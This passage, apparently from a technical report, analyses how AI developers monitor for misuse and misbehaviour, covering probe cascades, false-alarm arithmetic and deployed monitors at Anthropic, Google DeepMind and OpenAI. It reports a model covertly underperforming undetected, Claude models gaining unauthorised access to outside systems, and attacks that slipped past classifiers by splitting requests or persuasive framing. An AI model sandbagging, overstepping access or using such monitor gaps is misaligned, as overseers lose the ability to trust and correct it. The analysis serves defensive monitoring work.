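Theodoro also found that the estimates can become unreliable while their 95% intervals hardly widen. In one simulation, the logs lost 20% more of the actions that couldn't be seen in the final-state record, and the share of intervals containing the true count fell to 18.7%.

False alarms, by contrast, raise the estimate. If each detector in the example also raised ten false alarms that the other didn't, the formula would give 70 × 60/30 = 140. In a simulation of unreliable disease reports, *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) found that the usual method gave an average of 697 cases when there were 500. Reviewers therefore need to confirm the alarms before anyone counts the overlap.

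Ge and colleagues make the two sources independent by using a random sample of the whole population as the second "detector", chosen without regard to the first detector's results. For probes, reviewers would read a random sample of all traffic without knowing which conversations had been flagged. The developer would then count the confirmed cases among flagged conversations, use the unflagged part of the sample to estimate the number among all unflagged conversations, and add the two.

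In the simulation with 500 cases among 5,000 people, estimates of the number of cases from a random sample of 100 had a standard deviation of 148. Combining the sample with the existing reports reduced this to 104. If harmful conversations are much rarer than the cases in that simulation, say one in 10,000, a sample of 100 will almost always contain none, so the developer still needs a very large audit.

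### Narrow probes, a general probe or an anomaly detector

When a developer can name a harm and collect examples of it, a narrow probe is usually the better choice. The table compares three ways to allocate a 1% total false-positive rate, using the normal curves from the section on probability. The narrow probes are strong, each catching 90% of its target harm at a 1% false-positive rate. The general probe catches 43%, and I assume it does equally well on unlisted harms.

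| Probes | Recall on ten listed harms | Recall on an unlisted harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ten narrow, 0.1% each | 70% | about 1% |
| Ten narrow, 0.05% each, and one general, 0.5% | 62–75% | 34% |
| Eleven narrow, 0.09% each | 69% | 69% if the eleventh covers it, otherwise about 1% |

Adding an eleventh narrow probe lowers the recall of the other ten by only one point. The general probe lowers their recall by more but also catches some harms that nobody listed. With the general probe added, recall on the listed harms falls to 62% if it catches only what the narrow probes already catch, and rises to 75% if its misses are independent of theirs.

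A text classifier can also fill gaps in the probes' coverage. In Fomin's tests, Llama Guard caught 97% of plain harmful requests and 29% of jailbreaks, while a held-out probe with a similar false-positive rate caught 65% of the plain requests and 60% of the jailbreaks. Their different strengths make the pair more promising than two similar probes.

An anomaly detector needs no examples of harm. It measures how far a conversation's activations h lie from the average μ of harmless traffic, often with the Mahalanobis distance:

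√((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of activations on harmless traffic. The formula measures a shift relative to how much those activations normally vary in the same direction. If two uncorrelated coordinates have standard deviations of 1 and 5, a shift of 3 gives a distance of 3 along the first and 0.6 along the second.

Such a detector could flag a new kind of harm, but it would also flag a recipe in a language that is rare in its training data. It would miss the romance scam from the first table, because each friendly message is ordinary. Fomin tested a related method that compares a prompt's distance from the average harmful prompt with its distance from the average harmless one. It correctly classified 76.0% of held-out prompts and 32% of BIPIA, compared with 81.8% and 63% for the linear probe. Because this method uses harmful examples, its results are only indirect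 evidence about pure anomaly detection.

An anomaly score may be more useful for choosing which conversations to audit than for raising alarms. Among conversations that no probe flagged, reviewers could read a larger share of the unusual ones and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. When they find a harm that the existing probes don't cover, they could give the developer examples for a new narrow probe.

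## What deployed monitoring systems show

The monitoring systems that AI companies have described mostly use probes in a cascade, in which a detector that needs little compute selects the inputs for one that needs more. A probe's false alarm then uses some extra computing time, and the user notices only if a later stage also flags the input. This makes the combined false alarms of many probes easier to tolerate than under the OR rule alone, but the later stages can make the same mistakes as the probes.

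### The arithmetic of a cascade

Suppose a probe sends 10% of harmless conversations to a reviewer, a language model that reads the text, and the reviewer flags 1% of those. The final false-positive rate is 10% × 1% = 0.1%, or 1,000 false alarms per million harmless conversations. Recall multiplies the same way. If the probe sends on 95% of harmful conversations and the reviewer flags 90% of those, the two together catch 85.5%.

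The 85.5% is correct only if the developer measured the reviewer's recall on conversations that the probe had passed on. If the reviewer catches 90% of *all* harmful conversations, the cascade catches between 85% and 90%. It reaches 90% when the probe misses only conversations that the reviewer would also have missed. The reviewer can't catch conversations the probe doesn't pass on, so developers have a reason to set the probe's threshold low and accept many false alarms at that stage.

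The same issue affects false alarms much more. Suppose the reviewer flags 1% of all harmless conversations when tested alone. In a cascade, it receives only the harmless conversations that the probe wrongly flagged, and it may flag more than 1% of them. The table applies the correlation formula from the section on probability to a probe that flags 10% of harmless traffic.

| Correlation between false alarms | Reviewer's false-positive rate on what it receives | Final false-positive rate |
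|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.4% |
| 0.2 | 7% | 0.7% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 1.0% |

A correlation of 0.3 is almost the highest possible with these two rates. At that correlation, the probe removes hardly any of the reviewer's false alarms and only saves computation. A bank's training manual on fraud could cause this overlap, because both detectors may mistake it for a fraud attempt. Developers should therefore measure the reviewer's false-positive rate on harmless conversations that the probe has passed on. These conversations would also be good hard negatives for training the reviewer.

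### Many probes in front of one reviewer

Suppose ten probes each flag 1% of harmless conversations and catch 90% of their own type of harm, and any alarm sends the conversation to the reviewer. If the probes' errors are independent, the reviewer receives 9.6% of harmless conversations. If the reviewer then flags 1% of those and 90% of the harmful conversations it receives, the cascade has a false-positive rate of about 0.1% and catches 81% of each type of harm. Without a reviewer, keeping the combined false-positive rate to even 1% would require each probe to flag only 0.1% of harmless conversations, which would lower recall to about 70% on the normal curves used earlier.

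The reviewer accounts for nearly all the computation. By the operation counts in the first section, running a small text classifier as the reviewer on a tenth of the traffic takes about 200 times as much computation as running ten probes on all of it. Overlap between the probes' false alarms therefore saves computation, because the reviewer receives fewer harmless conversations. But a text that sets off several probes may be unusually likely to fool the reviewer.

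Cross-talk can do more damage in a cascade than under the OR rule. Suppose a fraud request sets off only the weapons probe, and the system sends it to a reviewer with instructions to look for weapons. The reviewer finds none and clears it, so the system misses a harmful request it had already flagged. A developer can prevent this by having the reviewer check every alarm for all the harms on the list.

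### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues studied probes for a single trait, cyber misuse, and Google used their findings when it deployed such probes on its Gemini models. The probes they studied read only the user's input. Their cascade sends a prompt to a language model for classification if its score falls between two thresholds. Prompts that score below the lower threshold pass, and those that score above the upper one raise an alarm.

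The upper threshold lets the probe raise an alarm that the language model might have dismissed. The table shows an invented example.

| Probe's score | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below both thresholds | 5% | 91.9% | No alarm |
| Between them | 35% | 8% | Language model decides |
| Above both thresholds | 60% | 0.1% | Alarm |

If the language model flags 90% of the harmful prompts it receives and 1% of the harmless ones, the cascade catches 60% + 31.5% = 91.5% of harmful prompts and flags 0.1% + 0.08% = 0.18% of harmless ones. If the language model also had to confirm the highest scores, at the same rates, the cascade would catch 85.5% of harmful prompts and flag 0.08% of harmless ones.

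In the study, a cascade that sent about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide. Another version did better than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, which implies that at most about 2% of the prompts went to Flash, if those prompts were of average length.

Kramár and colleagues summarise each detector's performance as a weighted average of its false-positive and miss rates, with most weight on false alarms for ordinary harmless prompts. The average is useful for choosing a threshold, but it can't be used to calculate the combined false-alarm rate of several detectors. For example, suppose false alarms are weighted 0.8 and misses 0.2. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate and a 20% miss rate scores 4.8%, and so does one with a 4% false-positive rate and an 8% miss rate. Ten independent detectors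 of the first kind would flag 9.6% of harmless traffic, and ten of the second kind would flag 33.5%.

The test conditions were demanding. Four of the study's nine error rates come from kinds of prompts absent from training: long harmless prompts, long attacks, existing jailbreaks and attacks generated by automated red-teaming. The researchers also chose their thresholds on data that differed from the test data. However, their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor. The main experiments also cover only one trait, so they provide no evidence on how the errors of probes for different harms overlap.

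### Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham and colleagues developed their system at Anthropic to stop Claude, the company's model, from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe screens all traffic. If the probe flags an exchange, the system sends it to a later stage that uses more compute and combines the probe's score with that of a separate text classifier. Only an alarm at this later stage leads to a refusal.

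The later stage examines the reply together with the conversation that led to it. Anthropic's previous system examined replies in isolation, so attackers could split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, for instance by scattering it through computer code and asking the model to reassemble it. Anthropic addressed this coverage gap, in which no single part reaches the threshold, by changing the classifier's input rather than adding a probe for another harm.

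The published refusal rate for the whole system is 0.05% of production traffic, or about 500 exchanges per million. This rate is more useful to a developer than a separate rate for each component because it already accounts for any overlap between the components' errors. Some of the refusals may be correct, so false alarms make up at most 0.05% of traffic.

No comparable figure exists for recall on live traffic. Cunningham and colleagues report more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, in which people tried to get past the system. This shows that the system is hard to break, but it can't be used to calculate the share of harmful requests the system catches. The system also covers only a narrow group of related harms, so its low refusal rate doesn't show what the rate would be if Anthropic added probes for fraud, harassment and surveillance.

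### Cybersecurity monitors for Claude

Anthropic released six cybersecurity probes with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The *System Card* (2026) for that model has sections on how the model responds to harmful and harmless requests, but none on the probes' accuracy. If each probe flagged 1% of harmless conversations, the whole set could flag between 1% and 6%, depending on how much the false alarms overlapped. To narrow that range, outsiders would need the rate for the whole set or a count of how often probes flagged the same conversation.

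Anthropic has published much more about what the cyber classifiers on a later model, Claude Fable 5, are meant to catch. It sorts requests into four categories but does not say whether the classifiers read text or activations.

| Category | Example | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many, block a large fraction |
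| Benign | Fixing known flaws in code | Allow |

The partial blocking in the third row comes from what Anthropic calls a safety margin. The company sets the boundary so that a request has to look clearly safe to get through, and it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A developer's false-positive rate then depends on what it counts as an error, so two developers could publish very different rates for identical behaviour. Suppose the classifiers block 500 prohibited or high-risk requests, 400 low-risk ones and 100 benign ones. The share of false alarms is 10% if only blocks on benign requests count as errors, and 50% if blocks on low-risk requests count too.

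The list of exclusions shows how a coverage gap can arise at the border between two traits. Phishing that delivers malware is in the prohibited category, but fraud and scams without malware or another cyber element are outside the classifiers' scope. The classifiers are therefore meant to cover an email that tricks an accountant into opening an infected file, but not one that tricks the accountant into paying a fake invoice. Separate classifiers cover some of the excluded activities. To avoid a gap here, Anthropic would need a fraud detector that covers all the fraud and scams these classifiers exclude.

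Anthropic added a new classifier to Fable 5 after the existing ones missed an attack. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the new classifier blocks over 99% of attempts to use the jailbreak technique that led to US export controls on the models. This figure measures recall on one known technique, and the new classifier may still miss the next one, as the old classifiers missed this one.

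An alarm can also lead to more than a blocked reply. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), the company may warn users it suspects of violations, or limit or end their access. Correlated errors matter here because reviewers may treat several alarms as separate pieces of evidence. If four probes tend to raise false alarms on the same texts, an account with four alarms may be hardly more suspicious than an account with one.

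### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI monitors its own models internally for misbehaviour, especially unauthorised actions by agents, using a system with layers numbered 0 to 3. Activation probes score each token the model produces and send suspicious cases to a model-based reviewer. The next stages are an investigative agent and an automated investigation, after which people respond. OpenAI applies this monitoring to every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

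Long cascades can reduce false alarms to very few, but each layer also loses some real cases. If the probes pass on 5% of harmless activity and each of the three later layers passes on 10% of what it receives, 50 of every million harmless cases reach a person. If each of the four layers passes on 95% of the real cases it receives, 81% of real cases reach a person. Accuracy figures for the investigative agent alone would omit most of that loss, because the agent never receives the cases that earlier layers dropped.

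OpenAI evaluates the system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, red-teaming and audits of current internal traffic. Recorded incidents and simulated attacks measure recall only on behaviour that someone has already noticed or thought of. An audit can find missed cases outside these groups if it includes a random sample of activity that no layer flagged. If the probes send 10% of traffic to the reviewer, adding a random 1% of the rest increases the reviewer's work by only 9%. The results can then be used in the estimates of missed cases described in the last section, although the reviewer will still miss any harm in the sample that it doesn't recognise.

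In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its monitors had not flagged a case of covert underperformance, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can and hides this. Such behavior is hard for a cascade to detect, because a deliberately poor answer can look like an honest failure and need not contain anything alarming. One case shows that this gap in coverage exists, but not how often models behave this way. Comparing a model's results with what it achieves elsewhere may reveal underperformance that no single transcript does. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring as one of three approaches, alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits, each with shortcomings.

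### Misuse that other methods had missed

The clearest evidence of gaps in live misuse monitoring comes from a method that Anthropic added in 2026. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (2026), Zhang, Xia and colleagues describe how the system adds a short instruction after each of Claude's replies to assess the conversation. The assessment covers whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation.

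Since June 2026, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified, and it has helped the company improve its other classifiers. The existing detectors therefore had a gap, even though they formed several layers. These findings don't show how large the gap was, because self-assessment may have found nearly all the remaining misuse or only the part that Claude recognises easily.

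Zhang and colleagues compared self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 with a stronger classifier. At a 1% false-positive rate, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that the classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The stronger classifier is also a prompted language model, so these percentages measure agreement between two detectors. Suppose 100 conversations are harmful and the stronger classifier catches 80 of them. Self-assessment then catches about 62 of those 80, plus anywhere from none to all of the other 20, so its true recall could be anywhere from about 62% to 82%.

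The false-positive rate has a similar problem if the researchers measured it against the same classifier. If the stronger classifier flagged 1,000 of a million conversations, self-assessment would flag 780 of those and about 9,990 others. If 2% of the others were harmful, self-assessment would have found about 200 harmful conversations that the stronger classifier missed, but all 200 would count as false alarms. People have to read some of the conversations on which the two detectors disagree to find out which is right.

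Like a multi-label monitor, self-assessment uses one detector to cover many harms and name the harm it finds. It works through an instruction, so covering a new harm may require rewording the instruction instead of collecting thousands of labelled examples. Its weakness is that the model judges its own conversation. If a user has persuaded Claude that a harmful request is legitimate, Claude still reads the persuasive text when it assesses the conversation. Mishra and colleagues found that such framing made models answer harmful requests and also got past two separate detectors, so self-assessment could well miss the same requests.

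Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents cases in seven areas that a set of probes would have to cover: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs). A developer with probes only for cyber and biological misuse would have no probe for the other five. One case involved a network of fake dating apps. Such an app could share much of its code with a real one, so a fraud probe applied to one coding request at a time might not flag anything.

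The cases can't be used to estimate how common each harm is, because Anthropic selected them as notable and novel. They also provide little evidence about Fable 5's classifiers, because all of the misuse except one case of distillation involved less capable models.

Detectors also miss misuse that is spread over many requests, and privacy agreements can make it harder to detect. Anthropic has agreed not to keep some business customers' conversations, so it can't look back over a user's history. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that helps these customers spot such misuse while the data stays in their own cloud. Anthropic opened it for public testing in November 2026.

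### Traffic that no detector examined

Even accurate detectors leave gaps in coverage when they are switched off. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed that the company's biological filters had been off for 133 million contractor conversations with Claude. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flagged traffic. Several filters controlled by one setting can all fail at once, even if their errors are independent when they run. Without logs, nobody could discover the problem by reading past alarms.

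Anthropic later ran another model, Claude Sonnet 5, over every message people had sent during the affected period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate red-teaming and 62 from neither. Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

This is reassuring about the transcripts that Sonnet 5 flagged. The 30 random transcripts all came from that group, so reading them could reveal false alarms but not misses. To estimate what Sonnet 5 missed, staff would have had to read a random sample of the transcripts it did not flag.

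A search for incidents involving Claude shows the same problem with a different cause. During some cybersecurity evaluations, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. The evaluators had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. An AI agent had helped select those transcripts, and it missed a set from runs that also had internet access, which contained a fourth incident.

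Anthropic then ran a two-stage search over about 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million (1.9%) for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding all four known incidents is weak evidence of high recall. A search that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time, so recall could be that low. The known incidents also came from evaluations built by a single partner, and unknown incidents might look different. The wider search largely fixed the original error, because it no longer depended on someone correctly guessing which transcripts had internet access.

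Outside reviewers could check such disclosures, but their access has been limited. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report. They wrote the review for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI risks. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but made no redactions. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review concerns misbehaviour by models, not misuse by customers, but it is a reason for caution about conclusions drawn from public descriptions alone.

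### Testing two designs on the same traffic

None of these disclosures shows whether a multi-label monitor would have done better than a set of probes, because the companies use different models, cover different harms and serve different users. A low refusal rate at one company may mean that its monitor is accurate or that few of its users ask about sensitive subjects. Even comparing one company's results before and after a design change is unreliable, because its users and attackers change too.

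A developer can compare two monitoring designs by running both on the same conversations, letting one block replies while the other only records its alarms. Reviewers then need to read only the conversations on which the two disagree. The table gives a hypothetical result for a million conversations.

| Flagged by | Conversations | Harmful, according to reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Both designs | 6,000 | not needed |
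| Only the probes | 4,000 | 80 |
| Only the multi-label monitor | 3,000 | 120 |

The multi-label monitor catches 40 more harmful conversations than the probes and flags 1,040 fewer harmless ones. Reviewers can work this out without knowing how many harmful conversations both designs missed, because those misses count equally against each. They could save more work by reading random samples of the 4,000 and the 3,000 conversations, but the difference would then have a margin of error.

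The active design can bias the comparison if it stops a reply that the other design would have flagged a few sentences later. The developer can avoid this by comparing the designs only on text that both have processed, such as the user's request, or by letting some flagged replies finish in a closed test environment where nobody receives them. The comparison would also have to include later stages of the cascade, because a design that sends the reviewer fewer but more confusing conversations could produce more false alarms.
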